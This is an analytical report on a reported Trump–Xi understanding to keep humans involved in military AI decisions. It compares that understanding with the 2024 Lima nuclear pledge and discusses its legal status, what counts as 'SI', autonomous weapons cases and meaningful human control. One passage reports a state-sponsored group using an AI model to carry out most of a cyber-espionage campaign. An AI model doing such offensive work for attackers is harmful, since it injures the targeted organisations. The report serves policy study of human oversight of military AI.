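On present evidence, the Shenzhen understanding is not a treaty as defined by the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, because it has no known text. Article 2 of the convention defines a treaty as an agreement "concluded between States in written form and governed by international law", whatever its title. China is a party to the convention, which contains most of the rules for making and interpreting treaties. The United States signed but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

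Under Article 3 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an unwritten agreement can still have legal force even though the Convention does not cover it. Whether this one does depends on whether Trump and Xi meant to create a legal obligation. As heads of state they had the authority to do so, but nothing in the American accounts suggests that they meant to. Bessent spoke of what "should" happen, and American treaty lawyers usually use "should" for political intentions and "shall" for obligations. But he was speaking on television, so his choice of verb is only weak evidence.

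The classic example of a binding oral promise is the Eastern Greenland case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1933. In July 1919, Denmark's envoy told the Norwegian foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, that Denmark would not oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen, and said he hoped Norway would accept Danish sovereignty over all of Greenland. Ihlen replied eight days later that Norway would make no difficulties over Greenland. When Norway claimed part of eastern Greenland in 1931, Denmark sued. The court held that Ihlen's reply bound Norway because he had given it on his government's behalf, in response to a foreign government's request, on a matter within his responsibilities.

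Trump and Xi had at least as much authority as Ihlen. But Ihlen's promise concerned one specific claim, whereas Bessent's rule depends on what counts as a "major" operation. Ihlen also wrote down what he had said, which is good evidence of it, while for Shenzhen there is only an American official's account of what Xi accepted. No one outside the two governments knows whether one president asked for an assurance and the other gave it, or they just agreed in conversation that the idea was sensible.

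Bessent's television remarks probably did not bind the United States, and they could not have bound China. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had bound itself to stop atmospheric nuclear tests through public statements by its president and ministers, some of them broadcast. But those officials were announcing what France would do, and the court found that they intended to commit the country. Bessent was describing a conversation between other people, on a subject outside a Treasury Secretary's responsibilities.

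An unpublished text could change this analysis. In 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Gulf foreign ministers as a binding agreement, because they listed commitments that the ministers had accepted. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" may refer to a document, but if that document is only a set of American talking points, it would not be a binding agreement. A ruling on Shenzhen is very unlikely, since neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction.

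### Whether the administration has to tell Congress

American law has a separate test for whether a commitment must be disclosed to Congress. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the international agreements that presidents make without submitting them to the Senate as treaties. In 2022 Congress extended the act to significant non-binding instruments because senators thought they were losing track of what presidents were promising abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

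If Trump and Xi made a binding oral agreement, the U.S. Code's *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions* requires the administration to put its substance in writing. The Secretary of State reports to Congress each month on the previous month's agreements, so one concluded in November should be in the December report. The State Department normally has to post agreements online within 120 days after they take effect, but it may leave out those that address military operations, so the public might not see such an agreement.

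The Shenzhen understanding is much more likely to be non-binding, and the rules for non-binding understandings are less clear. The Act covers a non-binding instrument with a foreign government if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy. The State Department judges this partly by how important the instrument is to relations with the other country, whether it creates a new commitment for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested. A presidential understanding with China about the use of force would meet at least the first and last of these criteria.

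The understanding may still fall outside the Act because it was oral. Congress required the government to write down oral agreements but set no such rule for oral non-binding instruments, and the State Department's regulations do not appear to mention them. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Act's definition of non-binding instruments could arguably cover oral ones, but that courts might treat the omission as deliberate.

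The Act also exempts non-binding instruments that are based on the Pentagon's legal authorities. Trump would presumably have relied on his own constitutional powers, but the Pentagon would have to carry out the rule, so government lawyers could argue that the exemption applies. An instrument is not exempt just because it concerns military AI. The State Department has already reported one such instrument under the Act, a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

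The chair or senior minority member of the foreign affairs committee in either chamber of Congress can bring a non-binding instrument under the Act by writing to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee did this for US arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people removed from the United States, and the Secretary later handed over the diplomatic notes. A letter about the Shenzhen understanding might produce no documents, but the reply could at least show whether a text exists.

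### What Biden and Xi said in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of the APEC summit, when Biden had about two months left in office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI in general carefully and to develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner".

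China published the nuclear point in almost identical words. Its main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints next to the American one, omits the sentence on military AI. But within a day China's Foreign Ministry published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which lists both points among the "common understandings" from the meeting.

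The nuclear sentence does not mention AI in either government's main English text, although it comes in a passage about AI. In the Chinese-language version by Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, it is the last clause of a sentence on AI governance. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by calling for human control "instead of AI".

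In 2024, a point missing from the main Chinese readout appeared in another official text almost at once, so the Shenzhen understanding's absence from the Chinese readout of 19 November 2026 meant little at first. No known Chinese text has included it since, and the longer that lasts, the more it counts against Bessent's version.

### How China came to agree

The Biden administration had hoped to get the nuclear pledge a year earlier, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Some press reports had predicted a ban on AI in nuclear command and in autonomous weapons such as drones. According to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides did not even set up a formal discussion of the nuclear question. Biden's aides said only that Jake Sullivan, his national security adviser, would keep talking to Wang Yi.

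Fox News reported that in May 2024 Paul Dean of the State Department publicly invited China and Russia to match a pledge that the United States, Britain and France had already made. American and Chinese officials then met in Geneva for their first formal talks on AI. China rejected the principle there, according to Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council, quoted that June in The Washington Times (2024).

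In September, China also declined to sign the text of a military AI summit in Seoul. According to Fortune (2024), the text called it essential to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 60 signatories, including the United States, Britain and France.

Two months later, Xi accepted the Lima wording. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter suggested that the two sides had negotiated it beforehand and asked whether China's position had moved. Sullivan replied that they had no such agreement at Woodside but had one now, and left the reporter "to fill in the gaps".

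China's earlier hesitation has several plausible explanations. Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, said after the Seoul summit that China wanted to join discussions but was very wary of specific commitments that might "tie its hands in the future", according to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. A Lawfare article pointed out that Washington had already made the pledge on its own, so China would have gained no new American concession by joining. The article also suggested that Chinese officials may have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it.

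China was reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces at all. At arms control talks in November 2023, the United States proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and reducing the risk of clashes in space. Six months later, China had declined another meeting and given no substantive reply, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. China cited American arms transfers to Taiwan as its reason for not continuing the talks.

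Other governments had doubts about the nuclear pledge too. The United States included it in a draft political declaration on military AI in February 2023, but removed it from the November version to avoid putting countries off. Lawfare notes that it is unclear which countries objected or why.

The Lima wording may also have been easier for China to accept because it was narrower. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The Seoul text covered all actions concerning nuclear use. Biden and Xi mentioned only the decision. Under their wording, software could assess whether an attack was under way, recommend a response and select targets, as long as a person then decided. A government that wanted AI in its early-warning system could accept that more easily than the Seoul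 text. No Chinese official is known to have given this as the reason, but it fits China's refusal in September and its agreement in November.

The steps that the Lima wording leaves out, such as early warning, are also dangerous, because a president with ten minutes to decide depends heavily on what the warning system reports. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (July 2026) warned that putting AI into nuclear operations would probably raise the risk of miscalculation by weakening effective human control.

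### National pledges on nuclear weapons

The American commitment no longer depends only on presidential policy. Section 1638 of the annual defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes. Biden signed the act in December 2024, about five weeks after Lima, but Congress had been working on the bill for months, so the section was probably not a response to the meeting. The section is worded as a policy and has little enforcement behind it, but a later president cannot cancel it just by changing a policy document.

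Britain and France made their pledge jointly with the United States in 2022, in terms close to the Seoul text. Russia had not matched that pledge when Dean made his appeal in May 2024, and Russia was not part of the Lima statement. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack has killed the country's leaders. The Washington Times reports that Perimeter can launch missiles automatically and may still be in use. Accounts differ on whether a duty crew has to approve the launch, so it is hard to say whether the system would break a rule on human control.

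China made its clearest public commitment on this point in Lima. Xi's remarks in Shenzhen on nuclear weapons, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), were about abolishing them over time.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (November 2026) says governments find an algorithm that decides by itself to launch "relatively easy to disavow", but have not formally committed to renounce it. This fairly describes the Lima statement, which is a disavowal by two presidents with no procedure for carrying it out.

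### The two commitments compared

| | 2024 Lima statement | Shenzhen understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear weapons | None named; Bessent spoke of military decisions, actions and operations |
| Act covered | The decision to use the weapons | Launching a "major" operation; in one version, "any" military decision that SI makes |
| Wording | "human control" | a human "involved"; SI not "autonomous" |
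| Who published it | Both governments, in separate readouts | Neither government; Bessent described it on CNBC |
| Follow-up | No known joint measures to carry it out | None announced by early December 2026 |

This comparison excludes the second sentence of the Lima statement, on prudence in military AI, because it prohibits nothing. That sentence does show that a US president and Xi had discussed military AI beyond nuclear weapons before Shenzhen.

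Shenzhen can be seen as a significant extension of Lima because it covers a wider range of actions. The nuclear statement ruled out something that neither country seemed about to do. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. Both countries are already building AI into their conventional forces, so a limit there could affect real plans. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear* argued after Lima that an agreement on nuclear weapons would be "far easier to achieve" than one on other autonomous weapons. If Trump and Xi really accepted Bessent's rule, they reached the harder of the two agreements.

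But the difficulty of the subject is also a reason to doubt that they settled it. China took a year to accept one narrow sentence on nuclear weapons, and officials prepared that sentence in advance. There is no public sign of similar work on a much broader rule before Shenzhen. Xi could easily have agreed to the general idea, which matches his Defence Ministry's position, but he would have had more reason to hesitate over a precise rule.

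Bessent's version is also weaker, because it requires human involvement rather than the human *control* called for in the Lima statement and in Xi's appeal in Shenzhen. Taken literally, the Shenzhen understanding therefore covers many more actions than the Lima statement but gives less protection in the nuclear case. Bessent may not have intended the difference, but there is no agreed text to check his wording against.

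The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader in subject than the Lima statement but weaker as a commitment. The lack of a published text matters more than the breadth, because it leaves each government very little to hold the other to. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), dated 28 November, more than a week after the meeting, reported no explanation from either side of how the rule would work.

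The two countries could bring the Shenzhen understanding up to the level of the 2024 Lima statement without a treaty, by including one matching sentence on military operations in both of their readouts from the Miami summit. In Lima, Sullivan announced that the American readout would record the nuclear point as an agreement, and the Chinese readout then included it too.

### Whether the 2024 statement still stands

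The Lima statement had no end date or withdrawal procedure. Because it was a political commitment, Trump could drop it without telling anyone. Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the AI agreement.

Neither government is known to have renounced the 2024 statement. It is less clear whether the Trump administration has explicitly reaffirmed it. A May 2026 article on the website of CNDP India, a disarmament coalition, called the statement helpful and suggested that Trump and Xi could reaffirm it, which implies that they had not yet done so. APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* also recommends that the two countries' leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons.

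Political statements of this kind tend to last when later leaders repeat them. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed the sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" in 1985. Five nuclear powers affirmed it in January 2022, as the Arms Control Association recalls, and Trump, Xi and Putin did so again in Shenzhen. The three leaders left out the Lima sentence, but that is weak evidence that Trump or Xi has abandoned it, because Putin had never joined the Lima statement. Repeating a statement also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine shortly after affirming the sentence on nuclear war in 2022.

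Bessent's account offers some indirect support for the Lima statement. A nuclear strike is a major military action on any reasonable reading, so a president who accepts the Shenzhen rule also accepts that a human must take part in launching one. This commitment is close to the Lima one, though weaker.

The principle probably still holds in both countries. In the United States, the 2025 defence act supports it, regardless of Trump's view of Biden's diplomacy. In China, Xi, who accepted it, is still in power, and his Foreign Ministry listed it as a common understanding. It is less clear that the two governments still treat it as an agreement with each other, since there is no clear public sign that they have invoked it together since Biden left office.

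## Which technology and which military actions it covers

Without an agreed text, the scope of the Shenzhen understanding depends on a few words that Bessent used on CNBC. His three phrasings amount to three different rules:

- The decision rule: humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- The autonomy rule: SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- The launch rule: no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

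A weapon can satisfy one of these rules and break another, though Bessent probably thought of them as one rule. Neither government has said which of the rules Trump and Xi accepted.

### Whether "SI" means all AI

Bessent almost certainly meant AI of every kind. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI as whatever an existing statute counts as AI. The statute covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" influencing a real or virtual environment. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, concluded that the order changed the government's terminology but not the range of technologies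 that federal law covers.

Officials have used the term just as broadly. A State Department official told American diplomats to change every reference to artificial intelligence in their documents (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). On 13 November, after a failure had grounded flights across the country, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin about a possible AI-related error, and he replied, "We call it 'SI' around here." On its policy website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House counts executive orders from both of Trump's terms as orders on SI, although the first term ended in January 2021. It also offers "SI literacy" to schoolchildren, which can only mean ordinary AI tools.

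By mid-November the Pentagon had also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, though it said the office's mission had not changed (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). So in the department that would have to apply Bessent's rule, "SI" is a new label for existing programmes. Bessent must know the official usage, since he sits on the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced in October (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

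Some evidence supports the researchers' narrower meaning, since Trump took over an existing technical term, as Croxton (2026) noted in *'Super Intelligence'*. Trump justified the new name in the opening of his order by pointing to "today's frontier systems", meaning the most advanced models. On 4 December he said the technology "might be too super" at times and called for a little care. These remarks explain why he likes the name, but the order's definition settles its official meaning.

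That definition may not last. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline fell on 28 November, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, so the definition was under review when Bessent spoke. Congress might also prefer the narrow meaning. Giella reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would keep "SI" for frontier language models close to or past "the high bar of super intelligence".

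The meaning of SI determines which systems Bessent's rules cover. If SI means all AI, the rules cover the image-recognition software in the Maven Smart System, although an officer who decides what to attack would satisfy them. If it means only frontier models, the rules might cover the language models that staffs use to search intelligence and draft plans, but not the software that recognises a tank. If it means only systems that exceed human ability in nearly every field, the decision and autonomy rules probably restrict nothing that either country has deployed.

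Even the broad reading leaves it unclear whether some weapons are covered. The full statutory definition also refers to software that turns what it perceives into models and uses "model inference" to formulate options. Lawyers could argue over whether the Harpy does this when it matches a radar signal to the types in its memory. A government that wanted to keep such a weapon outside the rule could say it is automatic but not AI.

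The launch rule avoids all of this because, as AsiaOne quotes it, it does not mention SI. Taken literally, it would forbid a major operation started by a simple electronic trigger as well as one started by an advanced model. Bessent was talking about AI at the time and may not have intended this, but it is a sensible result, since a war started by a faulty sensor is no better than one started by a faulty language model.

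In the Chinese readout, Xi talks about AI, not SI. If Trump used the term SI when he raised the military point with Xi, the interpreter may have translated it literally, and a Chinese official reading the record could take the point as a rule about future machines. A real misunderstanding is unlikely, because Chinese diplomats already knew Trump's term. But Beijing could later use the literal meaning to narrow what Xi had accepted.

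### What "autonomous" excludes

The autonomy rule might forbid AI only from starting a major action on its own, which would make it nearly the same as the launch rule. Or it might also forbid AI from choosing and attacking targets on its own during a major action that people have started. That would be a much larger concession because it would limit how both countries could fight.

If a general orders a landing on a defended coast and drones without pilots find and destroy the guns on the beach, SI is autonomous in part of the landing but not for the landing as a whole. Bessent's phrase, "autonomous for major military actions", fits autonomy for a whole action slightly better, but the word "for" is only weak evidence.

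The Pentagon's plans support the same interpretation. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of having it operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon would be unlikely to build such a command if it understood the president to have given up autonomous weapons in every large operation. However, it may not have heard about the understanding, or may consider it too vague to act on.

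### "Any" decision and "major" action

The decision rule has no minimum size, so it covers even one interceptor fired at one incoming drone. Read literally, it also covers software that reroutes a fuel convoy or changes a radio frequency to avoid jamming, since these are military decisions too. Armed forces automate thousands of such choices and could not involve a person in each one. Bessent can't have meant to require that, which is a good reason to treat his "any" as loose speech.

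The autonomy and launch rules cover only "major" actions and operations, and no threshold is public. An action that uses little force can still risk a wider war. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani and nine other people near Baghdad airport, and five days later Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases housing American troops. If "major" refers to the risk of a wider war, the rules would have required a person to decide on the drone strike, but if it refers to the number of weapons, they would have let a machine decide.

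The consequences can't always be known in advance either. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking Iranian fighter and fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board. People made that decision, so a rule on human involvement would not have prevented it. But the crew believed they were defending their ship against one aircraft, which few people would call a major action. If the threshold depended on the outcome, neither the crew nor a machine in their place could have known before firing whether the action met it.

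An army that let drones choose their own targets one at a time, a thousand times a month, could do more damage than it would in a single operation that everyone agreed was major. Yet it might never launch an operation large enough for the rule to apply.

### What happens after the launch

The launch rule requires a person to take part when a major operation begins, but nothing in Bessent's words requires anyone to take part afterwards. A commander could approve an air campaign and leave each strike for the next month to software without breaking the rule.

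Even with old technology, a machine can attack long after a person decides to use it. Captor, an American naval mine from the Cold War, held a torpedo on the seabed and released it when its sensors detected a submarine. The people who laid it could not know which submarine it would attack, or when. AI makes this problem worse because software can now adapt a whole operation to events that nobody foresaw, so the original approval covers less and less of what happens.

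There is still a good case for a rule about starting major operations. The decision to begin one is usually the most consequential in the operation, and the one where a machine's error could start a war between two nuclear powers. Political leaders also normally have time to make it. A government can accept such a rule without slowing down its air defences, so it has less reason to cheat.

### Six hard cases

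The table applies each rule to six cases. This assumes that SI means all AI, and that taking part in a decision means doing something about that particular decision, not just having switched the system on earlier. If involvement were defined more loosely, most of the cases that the decision rule forbids would become unclear.

| Case | Decision rule | Autonomy rule | Launch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
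| A ship's missile defence on automatic | Forbidden: nobody takes part in the decision to fire | Permitted: stopping a missile is a small defensive act | Permitted: the ship is responding, not launching an operation |
| A drone that loses its radio link and picks its own target | Forbidden: no person chose the target | Unclear: one strike is small, but the target may be important | Permitted: a person sent the drone |
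| A swarm of several hundred drones that one order releases | Forbidden if the drones choose their own targets | Unclear: it could be one major action or hundreds of small ones | Permitted: a person gave the order |
| An AI agent conducting a cyber operation that an officer ordered | Unclear: the officer may approve the main steps but not the rest | Unclear: "major" has no known meaning for damage to computers | Permitted: a person started it |
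| An automatic missile strike in response to a satellite warning | Forbidden: no person takes part | Forbidden: the strike is plainly major | Forbidden: the system starts the operation |
| An AI-written campaign plan that a general signs | Permitted: the general takes part by signing | Permitted: the plan takes effect only when the general signs | Permitted: a person launches the campaign |

Navies have used automatic missile defences for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself, and Chinese warships carry a similar gun, the Type 1130. A missile flying just above the waves may leave a crew less than a minute to react. Neither navy is likely to give up the automatic setting, so either one would break the decision rule as soon as its fleet came under attack.

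When jamming cuts the radio link, many drones in Ukraine continue towards a target that a pilot has already chosen. The nearest documented example of a drone choosing the target itself is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. A UN panel of experts wrote in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons of this type, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator selected the target. The panel did not say whether the drones had killed anyone.

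The three rules differ most in how they treat swarms. In 2016 three US Navy fighters released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the following year a Chinese state company flew 119 drones together. These drones were unarmed, but the tests showed that one order could set a large group in motion. An armed swarm would satisfy the launch rule but break the decision rule hundreds of times. Whether it broke the autonomy rule would depend on whether anyone counted its attacks together.

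The best public evidence on cyber operations comes from espionage rather than war. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American AI company, reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. A government could say that people were clearly involved in such an operation, while its rival could say that the model had made thousands of decisions without them. An intelligence agency that ran one might also argue that it was not military.

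An automatic strike in response to a satellite warning is the only case in the table that all three rules forbid. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An automatic system would have had nobody to make that judgment. Accounts of the Soviet Perimeter system suggest that a leader could switch on a retaliation system during a crisis, and a government could try to argue that this leader took part in the later launch. Software could still put bombers on alert after a warning, since that is not a strike, although the other side might see it as preparation for one.

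The case of a general signing a plan that AI helped make is the one that ought to worry people who want real human control, because all three rules permit it however little the general understands of the plan. Planning software may shape a war more than any single drone does. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale AI to lead Thunderforge, a project to put AI into planning at American headquarters for the Pacific and Europe.

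If SI means only systems beyond human ability, the decision and autonomy rules would permit every case in the table that is possible with existing technology. The launch rule would still forbid the same cases as before, so it is the least sensitive of the three to how SI is defined, even though it forbids the least.

### What a definition would need

A usable definition would have to specify which systems it covers, how large a military action must be to fall under it, and how long a person's approval lasts. The first is the easiest to settle. The two governments could avoid the terms "SI" and "AI" and cover any system that selects or attacks a target without further human action, whatever software it uses. That would also remove the incentive to relabel a weapon as "automatic" to keep it outside the definition.

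The law of armed conflict already has a low threshold for the size of an action. Article 49 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". China is a party to the Protocol, while the United States signed it but never ratified it. This definition would exclude decisions about fuel convoys and radio frequencies but include every shot from a Phalanx gun, so the two governments would need an exception for defence against incoming weapons.

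A higher threshold comes from the law on when a state may use force in self-defence. In its 1986 judgment in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident" by its "scale and effects". This test suits the Soleimani strike better than a count of weapons would, because effects matter too. But the court set no numerical threshold, and lawyers have argued about the test ever since. In 2003 the same court did not rule out that mining a single warship might be enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

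Some arms control agreements set numerical thresholds, such as the Vienna Document of 2011, under which states in Europe, North America and Central Asia give notice of military activities that involve at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks or 500 armoured vehicles. Those thresholds suit armies that move by road and rail, but they would not cover a cyber operation, a strike on a satellite or a drone swarm that a few dozen people can launch. China and the United States have used the word "major" before, in a 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities, but notification was voluntary and the memorandum appears to set no comparable threshold.

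A list would probably work better than a single number. It could name acts that always need a person's approval, such as using nuclear weapons, striking the other country's territory, or attacking its warships, satellites or command systems. These acts are the most likely to start a war between the two countries, and an officer can recognise them without estimating their consequences. A general clause on scale and effects could cover other acts. Each approval would also need a time limit, and a commander would have to approve an operation again if its targets or area changed.

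### The case for leaving it vague

Trump and Xi may have had good reasons not to define anything. With a precise threshold, each side would know how far it could go. If the limit were 100 drones, a commander could release 99. Precise rules could also reveal how each navy sets its missile defences, which neither would want the other to know. Definitions also go out of date quickly. A definition based on the drones of 2016 might not have covered AI agents that attack computer networks.

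Imprecise wording has worked in an earlier agreement. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union told their ships to "remain well clear" of each other when necessary to avoid collisions. The Soviet side had wanted fixed distances, but the agreement set none. Dangerous encounters still became less common. But naval officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents, so they gradually worked out what the phrase meant in practice. No one has announced similar meetings for the Shenzhen understanding.

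Without such meetings, each government tends to read a vague term in its own favour. In 2011, while American forces were still carrying out air strikes in Libya, the Obama administration argued that its operations there did not amount to "hostilities" and so were not subject to a 60-day limit in US law. That dispute took place within one country, with a written statute and an active Congress, and China and the United States would have neither if they disagreed about "major" during a crisis.

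Vagueness about "major" is therefore easier to defend than vagueness about "SI" or "launched". Commanders may be more careful near an upper limit if it is unclear. But the two governments have not agreed on much if one thinks the rule covers every AI system and the other thinks it covers only machines that do not yet exist, or if one thinks a person must approve each wave of attacks and the other thinks a single order is enough. They could keep the public wording loose and still work through cases like those in the table privately, in the Super Intelligence Dialogue or between their officers.

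## What it means for a human to be involved

Bessent's word "involved" could describe both a general who spends a week on a campaign plan and a lieutenant who clicks "approve" 500 times in a morning. Specialists in military AI use narrower terms, which differ in how much the person can change the decision.

### Degrees of involvement

Three common terms describe a person's position in a single attack. They are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

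| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each attack beforehand | No attack takes place |
| On the loop | Watches the system and can stop it | The attack goes ahead |
| Out of the loop | Switches the system on and cannot intervene afterwards | The attack goes ahead |

A sailor supervising a Phalanx gun on automatic is "on the loop" because the sailor can switch it off, whereas humans are "out of the loop" once a Harpy is in the air because they can no longer intervene.

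The British roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a finer scale. At one end, a person studies a target and decides to attack it. Further along, the person chooses from a list of targets that software has drawn up, then only approves or rejects the software's choice, then has a limited time to veto it. At the other end, the software attacks with no human involved. A person who picks the target and a person who approves the software's pick are both in the loop, but the second has much less influence on who is attacked.

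A 2019 paper from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) adapted Sharkey's scale into "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers a weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part sets how much of the decision a person must make. Such rules could require less human involvement when a crew is defending a ship in open water than when it is searching for targets in a city.

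"Human judgement" is a standard for the decision to use force, rather than for a person's position in the loop. A commander exercises it by weighing whether an attack is necessary and lawful, and may do so hours before a weapon picks its target, so a weapon can meet this standard with everyone out of the loop. The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement. "Meaningful human control" is more demanding because the person's control must be informed and effective.

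Even the weakest of these arrangements fits the word "involved", because an officer who switches on a weapon and walks away has taken part in what follows. Bessent's separate limit on autonomy would probably rule out such an arrangement for "major" actions. But an officer who approves a target list without reading it satisfies every version of Bessent's wording, as does the general who signs a plan without understanding it.

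### What makes control meaningful

Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate with a series of reports and policy papers. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over individual attacks. In a paper for the organisation, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" mainly marks a concept that still needs defining. They left open how far away a person can be, in distance or time, and still have control.

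In 2016 Article 36 proposed four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed similar features, but there was no agreed definition, according to a post on its blog (ICRC, 2018).

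For an officer reviewing targets, these elements are information, time, the ability to refuse, and responsibility. Article 36's list includes the ability to refuse only implicitly, as part of intervening in time, but the other conditions achieve little without it. Officers may have a "reject" button and still be unable to use it if their commander punishes them for slowing down the strikes.

*Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, starts from the purposes of human involvement. One is to provide a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not become an attack on civilians. Another is to make it possible to hold someone legally responsible. A person can serve the second purpose without serving the first. An officer who had 20 seconds to decide is a poor fail-safe, but a court might still find it convenient to blame that officer.

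Article 36 also warned that legal judgement could become meaningless if governments interpreted "an attack" more and more broadly. Bessent's launch rule has the same weakness, because one approval can cover a whole campaign.

### Six minutes or 36 seconds

Suppose three officers working a ten-hour shift without breaks divide up a list of targets that software has proposed. Together they have 1,800 minutes, so each target gets six minutes of one officer's time if the list has 300 targets, and 36 seconds if it has 3,000.

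In six minutes an officer can read the summary, look at a recent image, check that the coordinates match it and search a list of protected sites. The officer may also have time to compare an older image, if the system already holds one. These checks could catch a wrong coordinate or a hospital that is on the list. Six minutes is not enough to send a drone for another look, watch who comes and goes for several days, or find out how old the original intelligence is. The officer can ask someone else to do those things, but only if the commander accepts the delay.

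In 36 seconds the officer can see that the picture shows a building, that the coordinates fall on it, and that the software has raised no warning. These checks mostly show whether the software's output is internally consistent.

A commander could restore the six minutes by assigning 30 officers instead of three, but armed forces buy this software partly to need fewer people. Before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

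### AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest known test of such a system. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. After three weeks the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

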